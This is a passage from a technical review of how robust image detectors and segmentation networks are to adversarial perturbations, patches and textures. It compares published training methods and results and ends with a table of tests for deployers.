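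A team that has to pretrain its own backbone, for instance because its detector uses a custom architecture, also has to count the compute for pretraining. Each five-step VOC run from a robust start saves 12.7 million passes. At that rate, it takes about 90 runs to recover the compute used by 300 epochs of two-step adversarial training on ImageNet, or 20 after allowing for the larger VOC images. The compute saved on a single segmentation network would not justify the pretraining by itself.

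Shorter pretraining lowers the break-even point. Cutting adversarial training on ImageNet from 300 epochs to 50 reduced the modified ConvNeXt-T's accuracy at 4/255 only from 49.5% to 47.5%. The ConvNeXt-S backbone for VOC was trained for just 50 epochs and still beat a clean start by 4.4 points of mIoU at 4/255 and 5.9 at 8/255, not far below ConvNeXt-T's gains of 5.9 and 6.4. If a 50-epoch backbone saves as much fine-tuning as a 300-epoch one, which no experiment has tested, the break-even point is about 15 runs when counting passes, or three or four after correcting for image size. A team that tries several learning rates and decoders will quickly reach that many runs.

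One-step training would reduce compute further. In a 50-epoch ImageNet run, Singh and colleagues got 46.4% with one attack step and 47.5% with two, and the one-step version needed two thirds as many passes. Li and colleagues suggest that free training could reduce the compute for adversarial pretraining to that of ordinary pretraining, but they did not test a backbone made that way.

A team that needs robustness at 8/255 doesn't have to repeat the whole ImageNet stage. Singh and colleagues trained their 4/255 ConvNeXt-T for another 25 epochs at 8/255, about 96 million passes. It then reached 29.6% ImageNet accuracy at 8/255, compared with 25.0% for a similar-sized transformer that another team trained at 8/255 from the beginning for 110 epochs. The architectures differ, so not all of the gain comes from the warm start.

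For detection, the break-even calculation may not apply, because it assumes that a clean start eventually reaches the same score, and in Li and colleagues' longer runs it never did. If longer training cannot close the gap, a team that needs an AP50 of 32 under attack on VOC cannot reach it by using the pretraining compute to train the detector for longer. It would have to pretrain adversarially or find a much larger set of labelled detection images. More images might not be enough either, since on COCO, with 118,287 training images, the robust start was still 7 to 9 points ahead under A_cls.

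## What feature pyramids, heads and decoders add to the vulnerability

A Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 backbone loses about half of its AP50 on COCO under attack, even after adversarial fine-tuning. Some of that loss could come from the layers after the backbone, and the larger their share, the less a better backbone can help. Most of the evidence suggests that the backbone matters more, but nearly all of it comes from comparisons that change several things at once.

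### How a pyramid spreads a change

Let L_k be the 1×1 convolution applied to the backbone map C_k, U the doubling of resolution, and S_k the 3×3 smoothing convolution. Leaving out constant terms, the pyramid computes

$$M_5 = L_5 C_5, \qquad M_k = L_k C_k + U M_{k+1}, \qquad P_k = S_k M_k$$

Each level is its own backbone map plus the enlarged level above. Substituting one level into the next gives, for the finest level,

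$$P_2 = S_2\big(L_2 C_2 + U L_3 C_3 + U^2 L_4 C_4 + U^3 L_5 C_5\big)$$

All these operations are linear, so changes follow the same formula. If an attack changes each map C_j by ΔC_j, then

$$\Delta P_k = S_k \sum_{j=k}^{5} U^{\,j-k} L_j\, \Delta C_j$$

A change to C5 reaches every pyramid level, while a change to C2 reaches only P2. One altered position in C5 becomes an 8 × 8 block in P2, which smoothing widens to 10 × 10.

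This spreading makes the detector more vulnerable only if the changes add up faster than the useful signal does. Suppose the four terms in P2 are unrelated, each has a typical size of 1, and an attack shifts each by 0.1, or 10%. The terms partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √4 = 2. If all four shifts point the same way, they add up to 0.4, or 20% of the sum. If the shifts are also unrelated, they add up to about 0.2, and the relative change stays at 10%. A white-box attacker can search for shifts that line up but cannot set them independently, because all four terms come from the same pixels.

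ImageNet adversarial training optimises the final class scores, which depend on C2, C3 and C4 only through C5. A perturbation can shift C2 a great deal without raising the classification loss, as long as later stages cancel the shift. A feature pyramid sends C2 to the heads without passing it through those stages. P2 should therefore be the most exposed level, and small objects should suffer most, though this is inferred from the architecture rather than measured.

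### Early features under attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attacked the final output of a ResNet-152 classifier at ε = 8/255 and used a linear probe at each layer to see which class the features resembled. The intermediate features still resembled the original class, not the attack's target class. Attacks on the final output may therefore rarely produce the worst changes to early features, in which case adversarial training would rarely correct them. However, the ResNet-152 had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how stable C2 is in a robust backbone.

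Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested robust classifiers in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They measured how far adversarial images move the features at a given layer, then used PGD to perturb those features directly, scaling the perturbation to that distance. The later layers were less robust to this perturbation than the whole network was to a perturbed image. A feature pyramid attached to the middle of a backbone might have the same problem.

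However, an attack on the features can create changes that no perturbed image would produce. Kumari and colleagues also looked for pixel perturbations that reproduce the harmful feature changes. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations left the classifier with 47.46% accuracy, about the same as under ten-step PGD (47.41%). The weakness in the later layers seems hard to exploit by changing pixels, at least for that network.

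A few epochs of training against feature changes still helped, giving 53.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 46.2% after further ordinary adversarial training. A detector team could try the same on C2 to C5, but would need to confirm the gain with stronger attacks than Kumari and colleagues used.

### A linear head on a robust encoder

The best direct evidence that a head can expose a weakness comes from Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They used vision transformers trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. To make an encoder f robust, they fine-tuned a copy f_R on ImageNet with a method called DeACL, which minimises

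$$d\big(f_R(x),\, f(x)\big) + 2\, d\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}),\, f_R(x)\big)$$

where d measures how much two embeddings (the encoder's output features) differ in direction. The first term keeps the features useful, and the second keeps them stable under perturbation.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer to turn each image patch's embedding into class scores. They ran two 20-step attacks at ε = 8/255. EmbedAttack moves the embeddings as far as possible without using the head. SegPGD, which gives misclassified pixels less weight, computes its gradients through the head. The table gives mIoU as a fraction for one DINO encoder, before and after DeACL.

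| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | EmbedAttack | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | ordinary | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ADE20K | DeACL | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Cityscapes | ordinary | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cityscapes | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PASCAL VOC | DeACL | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

DeACL keeps more than half of its clean score under EmbedAttack but almost none of it under SegPGD. The pattern is similar in depth estimation, where the DeACL encoder's error rises from 0.68 to 0.92 under EmbedAttack and to 1.71 when the attack goes through the depth head.

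#### Why a small change can be enough

Nern and colleagues prove a condition under which a linear head's label cannot change. If g is the encoder, W_j the head's weights for class j, and f(x)_j the resulting score, then the label y is safe when

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{|f(x)_y - f(x)_j|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the shortest distance the embedding must move to change the predicted class. If the correct class leads another by 1 and the weight difference has length 2, moving the embedding just over 0.5 directly toward the other class flips the label. Moving it at right angles to the weight difference does not change the lead.

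A ViT-B/16 embedding has 768 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A random movement would therefore need a length of about 14 to have the same effect as a movement of length 0.5 in the most damaging direction. EmbedAttack searches for the longest movement rather than the most damaging one, so a network can withstand EmbedAttack and still fail under SegPGD.

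The condition is also conservative, because many labels survive attack without meeting it. Nern and colleagues put a linear head on a robust ImageNet classifier and tested it on scene photographs. 56.2% of the images met the condition, but 85.3% kept the correct label under attack, so a new linear head doesn't always destroy robustness.

#### Was the encoder robust enough?

The DeACL encoder may never have been very robust. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned it at ε = 4/255 but attacked it at 8/255, and they report no scores at 4/255. By their description, they also made the perturbed training images by attacking the original encoder, whereas ordinary adversarial training attacks the current weights.

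The classification results support this explanation. With a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the DeACL encoder has 91% clean accuracy, 73% under EmbedAttack and 2% under PGD, so the failure isn't specific to dense prediction. STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, is the only dataset on which the encoder keeps more accuracy under PGD (23%).

These experiments show that testing only with attacks on the embedding can greatly overstate the robustness of the finished network. They don't show that a head makes a robust backbone vulnerable, because an encoder that fails on simple classification under PGD is a poor example of a robust backbone. The linear head also had no adversarial training, unlike the heads in adversarial fine-tuning.

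### Three detectors on one backbone

If the later layers were a major cause of vulnerability, very different detectors should differ in robustness even when they share a backbone. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three COCO detectors from one robust ResNet-50, which makes it possible to test this at ε = 4/255.

| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone maps used | C2 to C5, with pyramid | C3 to C5, with pyramid | one map, no pyramid |
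| Source of the boxes | anchors, refined by a second head | each position of the maps | transformer |
| AP50, clean | 49.3 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| AP50 under A_cls | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Share of AP50 kept | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| COCO-style AP, clean | 29.9 | 30.5 | 31.8 |
| COCO-style AP under A_reg | 19.7 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| Share of AP kept | 66% | 89% | 79% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the similar scores under the class attack that the detection-specific layers may not be critical when the backbone is robust. They also gained a little robustness by moving computation from the heads to the backbone.

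Under the box attack, however, Faster R-CNN loses a third of its AP and FCOS only a ninth, so the choice of head does affect how well a detector locates objects. One possible reason is that Faster R-CNN predicts each box in two stages, and an attack can disturb both. But the detectors also use different box losses, so A_reg may just be a weaker attack on FCOS.

DN-DETR, which has no pyramid, keeps a larger share of its AP50 under A_cls than Faster R-CNN and FCOS. It is again slightly ahead with the better ConvNeXt-T backbone, keeping 62% while the other two keep 58% and 59%. But with a clean start it keeps only 41%, less than Faster R-CNN (45%) and FCOS (50%), so the comparison gives no consistent sign that a pyramid makes a detector more vulnerable.

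Similar scores could also mean that all three designs add about the same vulnerability. As a rough check, the ResNet-50 itself keeps 55% of its ImageNet accuracy at 4/255, and the detectors keep 52% to 56% of their AP50. Accuracy and AP50 are different scales, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is no obvious extra loss from the later layers.

Li and colleagues' frozen-backbone run on PASCAL VOC, which scored 30.0 under A_cls, is more informative about early features. Its C2 to C5 features came directly from ImageNet adversarial training and were stable enough for the pyramid to use.

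The pyramid and heads may need to train on perturbed images to benefit from the backbone's stability. Awais and colleagues also froze most of a robust backbone, which they had not done in their failed naive swap, but they trained the later layers on clean images. Their RetinaNet scored about 20 at the same budget, under a weaker attack. The detectors differ, so the ten-point gap is only suggestive.

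### Perturbations made for other detectors

Li and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one detector damage another, as they should if the two share a weakness. They paired each of the three detector designs with ResNet-50 and with ConvNeXt-T. Perturbations transferred better between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with different ones.

How much a shared backbone helps perturbations transfer depends on the detector under attack. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T has an AP50 of 55.4 on clean images and 32.4 under its own white-box attack. Its AP50 drops to 36.3 under perturbations made for FCOS with the same backbone, but only to between 41.0 and 42.6 under perturbations made for the three ResNet-50 detectors. The backbone matters much less for DN-DETR with ResNet-50. Its AP50 falls from 49.1 to about 34 under perturbations from the other ResNet-50 detectors,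 and to between 35.3 and 35.9 under perturbations from the ConvNeXt-T detectors.

In the first case, a perturbation made for a different head causes 19 of the 23 points of damage that a white-box attack causes. This suggests that most of the weakness is in features that the two detectors share. But detectors with the same backbone architecture also started from the same checkpoint, and the recipe's low backbone learning rate keeps their backbone weights close to it. The experiment can't show whether the attack transfers because of the shared architecture or because of the nearly identical weights. Repeating it with a second ResNet-50 from a separate adversarial training run would distinguish the two.

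### Where attacked detectors fail

Li and colleagues used COCO's analysis tool to see which errors the class attack causes. The tool stops counting one kind of error at a time, such as misplaced boxes or mix-ups between similar classes, and measures how much the score improves. For all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false detections on background.

The choice of attack partly explains this. A_cls lowers the score of the correct class and can raise object scores in empty regions, so it should produce misses and false detections. The same breakdown under A_reg would probably show more misplaced boxes.

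Small objects do badly in every design. The table gives COCO-style AP on clean images, then under A_cls, with the share kept in brackets.

| Detector | ResNet-50, small | ResNet-50, large | ConvNeXt-T, small | ConvNeXt-T, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 → 5.6 (37%) | 40.7 → 22.2 (55%) | 19.3 → 7.4 (38%) | 46.8 → 28.7 (61%) |
| FCOS | 16.4 → 6.4 (39%) | 40.8 → 22.4 (55%) | 20.1 → 8.6 (43%) | 48.1 → 29.0 (60%) |
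| DN-DETR | 12.5 → 5.3 (42%) | 49.6 → 26.7 (54%) | 13.4 → 7.1 (53%) | 54.7 → 32.8 (60%) |

The best of Li and colleagues' redesigned detectors scores only 9.0 on small objects under attack. They argue that robustness at each size follows the detector's clean accuracy at that size. The sizes do rank in the same order with and without an attack, but small objects lose a larger share of their score than large ones.

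They suggest that multi-scale features, which normally help with small objects, stop working properly under attack. The table offers some support for this. Faster R-CNN uses the most early maps and keeps the smallest share of its small-object AP, while DN-DETR uses a single map and keeps the largest. The shares for large objects are almost the same, which also fits the pyramid argument.

This is weak evidence, because DN-DETR finds fewer small objects, and those it finds are probably easier ones that would survive an attack better. When both detectors start from clean backbones, FCOS keeps a larger share of its small-object AP than DN-DETR (38% against 36%). DN-DETR also has no pyramid and still loses about half of its small-object AP or more, so the pyramid can't be the main cause. Small objects may be fragile because they cover few pixels, which leaves the detector less information to average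 over.

### Training the shallow or the deep half

Li and colleagues attribute the backbone's importance to error amplification. A small perturbation tends to grow as it passes through a network, so it is easier to suppress early. If the backbone has already amplified it, suppressing it by adversarially training the heads is much harder.

They tested this idea on a classifier, starting from an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They split the network by depth into two parts with about the same number of weights and adversarially trained one part with the other frozen. They then attacked the result with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255.

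| Part trained adversarially | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80.64% | 38.56% |
| Deep | 76.22% | 9.88% |

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) reached the same conclusion by retraining different parts of VGG and ResNet classifiers. They linked the vulnerability to low-level feature extraction and found that retraining only the high-level layers was not enough to make the classifiers robust.

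This supports the idea that later layers can't repair a vulnerable backbone. It is weaker evidence on whether they add vulnerability to a robust one, because half a classifier is a poor substitute for a backbone. About 15 million of the roughly 23.5 million convolutional weights in ResNet-50 are in its last stage, so a split into equal numbers of weights falls around the start of that stage and puts about 13 or 14 of the network's 16 blocks in the "shallow" part. The test therefore compares training most of the network with training its last two or three blocks.

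The deep part also differs from a pyramid and heads in that it belongs to the backbone in a real detector, starts from trained weights, and takes a single feature map as input. A closer test would compare two versions of the same detector, one with a frozen robust backbone and cleanly trained heads, and the other with a frozen ordinary backbone and adversarially trained heads.

### The missing test of the pyramid

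No published experiment seems to compare the same detector on the same robust backbone with and without a feature pyramid. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, far more designs than Li and colleagues, but most of these models had no adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so their scores can't show which decoders are more robust. The few detectors that stood out under attack did so only with large backbones such as Swin-L or ResNet-101. That fits the view that the backbone matters more, although these detectors also had good clean scores.

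There is even less evidence on segmentation decoders. Croce and colleagues' robust UPerNet shows that a large decoder with a pyramid can work well, since it keeps 86% of its clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC at 4/255. But they paired each decoder with a different type of backbone, so none of their comparisons isolates the decoder's effect.

A controlled test would need at least three versions of one detector. The first would have the full pyramid. The second would keep the 1×1 convolutions but drop the coarse-to-fine connections, so that each P_k depended only on its own C_k. The third would use a single map. All three would need the same backbone, adversarial fine-tuning and attacks, with results reported for each object size. If the second version were more robust than the first, the cause would be the spread of perturbations between levels. If the third were more robust than both, the early maps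 would be the more likely cause, provided clean accuracy stayed similar.

### Limiting a detector's sensitivity by design

*LipSSD* limits how much the layers can amplify a perturbation, instead of relying on training to teach the detector to resist it. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every change δ. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by 1,024, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it at all.

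LipSSD applies a Lipschitz constraint to SSD with a VGG16 backbone. It uses convolutions that keep the length of a signal nearly unchanged, and replaces the usual activation and most pooling layers with versions that don't amplify changes. The constraint covers the backbone, the extra feature layers and the class head, but not the box head. The SLipSSD variant rescales the convolutions, which improves clean accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

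These are the AP50 scores on PASCAL VOC. The last three attacks are designed to create false detections, erase real ones and change their labels. The last two rows show results with MTD adversarial training added.

| Detector | ℓ2 budget | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | DAG | False detections | Erasure | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
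| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

The ℓ2 budgets are not comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets of the other detectors. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 3 spread evenly across them changes each by about 1.5/255.

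LipSSD becomes much more robust without training on perturbed images, but it loses 22 points on clean images. SSD with adversarial training reaches about the same score under A_cls at a larger budget, and has a higher clean score. Combining the two methods raises AP50 by up to 15 points on attacks that MTD doesn't train against. But an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each detector would reduce the combination to 13.2 and adversarial training alone to 15.1.

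LipSSD also gives some evidence that much of the ordinary SSD's vulnerability to the box attack comes from the features that reach the box head. LipSSD's own box head has no constraint, yet its AP50 under that attack is 33.2, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary SSD.

Clean accuracy drops less on simpler datasets. On KITTI, a driving dataset with three classes, LipSSD scores 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under A_cls at an ℓ2 budget of 1, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. *LipSSD* also tests a constrained FCOS, whose feature pyramid has the same kind of limit. On KITTI it scores 74.7 and 69.0, compared with 78.7 and 35.1 for the ordinary FCOS. A detector with a pyramid can therefore have low sensitivity, but no version constrains only the pyramid, so its share of the improvement is unknown. At KITTI's image size of 1024 × 1024, this budget is also very small, about 0.14/255 per value if spread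 evenly.

Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but running the detector requires no extra computation. The method is hard to combine with a robust backbone mainly because the constrained layers can't load existing ImageNet weights. *LipSSD* suggests that closing the gap in clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC may require pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet.

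## Patches, textures and other attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial fine-tuning at ε = 4/255 prepares a detector for small changes to every pixel. Making such changes normally requires access to the image file, but an attacker without that access can still put a printed sticker on a stop sign. Patch attacks like this one change a small area of the image by a large amount. Texture attacks cover most of an object's surface, for example with patterned clothing, so that they work from several angles.

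Robustness to small changes might carry over to patches, because in a linear model, adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm (ℓ∞ training) keeps the total absolute weight low, which also limits what a patch can do. But it doesn't stop the weight from concentrating in one place. Suppose two models each have a total absolute weight of 10 on an object's pixels, but one spreads it evenly and the other puts half of it on 4% of the pixels. Changing every value by 4 levels shifts either score by at most 40, so an ℓ∞ test doesn't distinguish the two models. A patch that covers that 4% and changes its values by 100 levels can shift the first score by 40 and the second by 500.

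### Training on patches and small perturbations together

*PBCAT* adds patches to the ℓ∞ recipe of Li and colleagues. For Faster R-CNN, training works as follows:

1. For each labelled object, choose with 50% probability whether to add a patch. If so, place a square at random near the centre of the object's box. For a square box, it covers 16% of the area.
2. Divide the square into 64 tiles and keep the half where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.
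3. Change the values in those tiles by up to 64/255, in steps of 8/255, to raise the detection loss.
4. Add a second perturbation of up to 4/255 across the whole image.
5. Update the weights and both perturbations by free training, with eight replays per batch.

Without the random position, a detector could learn to find the box from the patch. The whole-image perturbation is meant to prepare the detector for textures. Larger patches can hide the object and make training fail. In a version with 16 tiles, doubling the side of the square patch lowered AP50 from 78.3 to 63.4 under a patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 under a texture attack.

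Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours, compared with 34 for ℓ∞ training alone from the same robust ResNet-50.

### Results on people

*PBCAT* trains its detectors on COCO, then tests them on finding people. AdvPatch places a printed-style patch on people in the Inria photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of a computer-generated person, the first with a repeating pattern and the second with something closer to camouflage. All three are white-box attacks on the defended detector. These are the AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN:

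| Training | Clean, Inria | AdvPatch | Clean, synthetic | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ with MTD, ordinary backbone | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| ℓ∞ recipe of Li and colleagues, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT, robust backbone | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

ℓ∞ training clearly helps this detector against attacks it never trained on, and adding patches helps much more. Ten other defenses, most of which try to remove the patch or suppress its effect, scored no higher than 6.0 under either texture attack. Under AdvPatch, however, the patch-removal method Jedi reached 64.4 with a clean score of 92.3. This contradicts the claim in *PBCAT* that ℓ∞ training beat all of these defenses.

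The high clean scores are only for detecting people, who are usually large and easy to find in these images. *PBCAT* reports no clean COCO score for its own detectors, so the loss of clean accuracy across all 80 classes is unknown. With a patch covering 1% to 5% of every box on COCO, AP50 was 18.4 for the ordinary Faster R-CNN, 30.7 after ℓ∞ training and 37.8 with PBCAT. The ℓ∞-trained detector scores 49.3 on clean COCO images.

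The texture scores are also sensitive to small design choices. Keeping 30% of the tiles instead of 50% cut AP50 under AdvTexture from 60.2 to 43.7, and keeping 70% cut it to 19.0. The comparisons behind these choices use the same three attacks as the final results, so PBCAT may do less well against an attack that wasn't used to design it.

#### FCOS and DN-DETR

The other two detectors show that robustness from ℓ∞ training does not transfer reliably to these attacks. The COCO column again uses small patches on every object, and the remaining columns use the same person images as before.

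| Detector and training | COCO patches | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, ℓ∞ | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, ℓ∞ | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

*PBCAT* reports no clean scores for these detectors on the person images. On clean COCO images, Li and colleagues measured 46.6 for the ℓ∞-trained FCOS and 49.1 for DN-DETR.

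For FCOS, ℓ∞ training raises AP50 under AdvTexture from 0.0 to 30.1 but lowers it under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. For DN-DETR, it raises AP50 under AdvPatch by 21 points but gives no resistance to either texture attack. The FCOS drop may have occurred because the patch search worked badly on the ordinarily trained detector, in which case 53.9 overstates that detector's robustness. Under AdvPatch, PBCAT beats ordinary training by only 4.1 points for FCOS, compared with 40.3 for Faster R-CNN.

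### How much of this comes from the backbone

These results give little evidence of how much the backbone contributes. The ordinary and ℓ∞-trained versions of FCOS differ in both backbone and training images. The ℓ∞ and PBCAT versions both follow a recipe with a robust backbone, so the rise from 29.9 to 58.0 under AdvPatch comes from the change in training rather than from replacing an ordinary backbone.

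The two ℓ∞ rows for Faster R-CNN come closer to a backbone comparison. The robust-start version scores 29.1 points higher than the MTD version under AdvTexture, but only 1.5 higher under AdvPatch and 5.1 higher under AdvCaT. It also scores about three points higher on clean images, and the MTD version uses a different training loss. The large AdvTexture gap may be partly due to the backbone, but how much can't be determined from this comparison.

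An ablation suggests that a robust backbone is not enough on its own. When Faster R-CNN was trained with PBCAT using only whole square patches, without the small perturbation across the image, it scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, 1.6 under AdvTexture and 0.8 under AdvCaT, about as low as with ordinary training. If this run started from the robust backbone, as the default settings imply, then either the backbone's robustness didn't help against these attacks or patch training erased it. Adding the small perturbation raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5.

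*PBCAT* states that successful adversarial training of detectors requires a robust backbone, but does not test this. The claim is too strong for ℓ∞ attacks, since Li and colleagues' detectors gained some robustness even when they started from ordinary backbones. Testing it for patches would still require PBCAT training from both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, with the same settings except for the backbone's learning rate, which would be tuned for each.

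### Attacks built from the public backbone alone

A company may keep its detector secret but build it on a backbone that anyone can download. *Headless Horseman* (2020) showed that an attacker who knows only the feature extractor can fool a classifier built on it, without knowing the classes or the training data. Such attacks disturb the features and rely on the unknown later layers to turn the disturbance into wrong outputs.

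Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, extended this to universal attacks, where one perturbation or patch must work on many images. They attacked encoders trained without labels, using perturbations of up to 10/255 or patches covering 3% of the image. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, average success rates on classification tasks were 67% to 83% for perturbations and 91% to 95% for patches. If these rates count every wrong label, they include mistakes made without any attack. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, was only 69% to 74%.

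The attack also worked after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of an encoder's weights for classification. For detection and segmentation, they fine-tuned a Mask R-CNN on COCO, starting from a public ResNet-50, and report that the attack succeeded on both tasks. They plot those results but don't state AP or clean scores in the text, so the damage is hard to compare with that of other attacks.

An adversarially trained encoder, tested only on classification, slightly weakened the perturbation but had no effect on the patch. The perturbation succeeded again at a larger budget. This fits the results for ℓ∞-trained detectors, whose resistance to small changes often did not extend to large local ones.

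For segmentation, the nearest evidence comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues' EmbedAttack, which also ignores the head. Their robust encoder kept more than half of its clean mIoU under this attack. But EmbedAttack makes a new perturbation for every image and uses no patches, so the result doesn't establish how a robust backbone would fare against a universal patch.

Robust-start training may even help this attacker in one respect. Freezing the backbone, or training it at a tenth of the usual learning rate, keeps it close to the public checkpoint, so the attacker has a nearly exact copy of part of the detector. The copy's usefulness depends on how stable its features are, which a team can measure by attacking the public checkpoint and testing the resulting attacks on its own detector.

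### When the attacked object changes

In driving, an attacker may target an object the defender did not prepare for. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people. Neither detector used ℓ∞ training, and there is no mention of a robust backbone. The table shows attack success rates against the detector trained on stop signs, with each range covering several patch types. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places its box badly.

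| Attacked object | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Traffic light | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Car | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |
| Person | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
| Clean AP50 on COCO | 56.2 | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Adversarial training worked well on stop signs, helped partly on traffic lights and cars, and did not help with people. It also became less reliable when the attack changed from a solid patch to a semi-transparent overlay. At opacities up to 30%, AdROD resisted these overlays better than the stop-sign version.

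AdROD trains only on clean images. For each frame, it generates several slightly different detectors from random noise, scrambles small blocks of pixels differently for each, and merges the results. An attacker therefore can't know exactly which detectors will process the image. With ten detectors running continuously, speed on a small onboard computer fell from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A second version, which starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

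The patches in the table target the undefended detector, so the adversarially trained one might do worse against patches made for it. Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against attacks designed for it. An attacker who knew everything except the random noise raised the success rate of one stop-sign attack from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. AdROD modifies an existing detector, so a team could try it on a detector with a robust backbone, but Wu and colleagues did not test that combination.

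### When training data are scarce

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had only 780 training images from a camera above a street. They tried adversarial fine-tuning on a car detector but found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, and did not report the scores. A robust backbone should be most useful when data are scarce, because it has already been adversarially trained on a large dataset. Wang and colleagues note that robust pretrained models may not be available, especially for detection, and *ARMOR* does not compare robust and ordinary backbones as starting points.

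The proposed alternative, ARMOR, blacks out the background in some training images and puts random noise patches on the cars. It needs no adversarial search. The main results are average confidence scores for the real cars in 63 test images. The usual detection threshold is a score of 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch made for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
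| Patch made for the defended detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The gain looks much smaller in AP. Under the patch made for each detector, ordinary fine-tuning has an AP of 0.95 and ARMOR has 0.97. Both have an AP of 1.00 on clean images. AP depends on how boxes rank by confidence, so it stays high if the attacked cars still score above the background. A lower detection threshold might therefore recover many of the cars that the ordinary detector misses, at least on this small test set.

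When Wang and colleagues also varied the attack, ARMOR's confidence fell as low as 0.48. In tests with motion blur from moving toy cars, ARMOR had lower clean confidence than ordinary fine-tuning (0.65 against 0.95) but higher confidence under a printed patch (0.59 against 0.23).

### Tests to add to the ℓ∞ score

Digital tests don't fully replace printed ones. In *ARMOR*, the undefended detector's confidence was 0.14 under the digital patch and only 0.01 under the printed one. This conflicts with the argument in *PBCAT* that a defense which works digitally should work even better in the real world because printing and lighting weaken the attack. Clothing designed to fool an undefended detector is also too easy a test. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) used videos of clothes designed against an undefended Faster R-CNN,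 and adversarial training alone already gave very high AP.

A deployer should therefore run the following tests on the finished detector. For each test, the deployer also needs the clean AP50 on the same images and the share of objects found at the confidence threshold the system will use.

| Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Random noise patch | Covering part of the object is enough to hide it, so the weakness is not specifically adversarial |
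| White-box patch, at several sizes and positions | Resistance to small changes does not extend to large local ones, and training probably needs patches |
| White-box texture, from several angles | The detector can't cope when the attack covers most of the object, even if it resists patches |
| Classes, shapes and opacities absent from training | The defense depends on the particular attacks it trained on |
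| Perturbation and patch made from the public backbone | Keeping the detector's weights secret gives little protection |
| Newly printed patch, filmed on site | The digital test missed something about the real attack or the camera |
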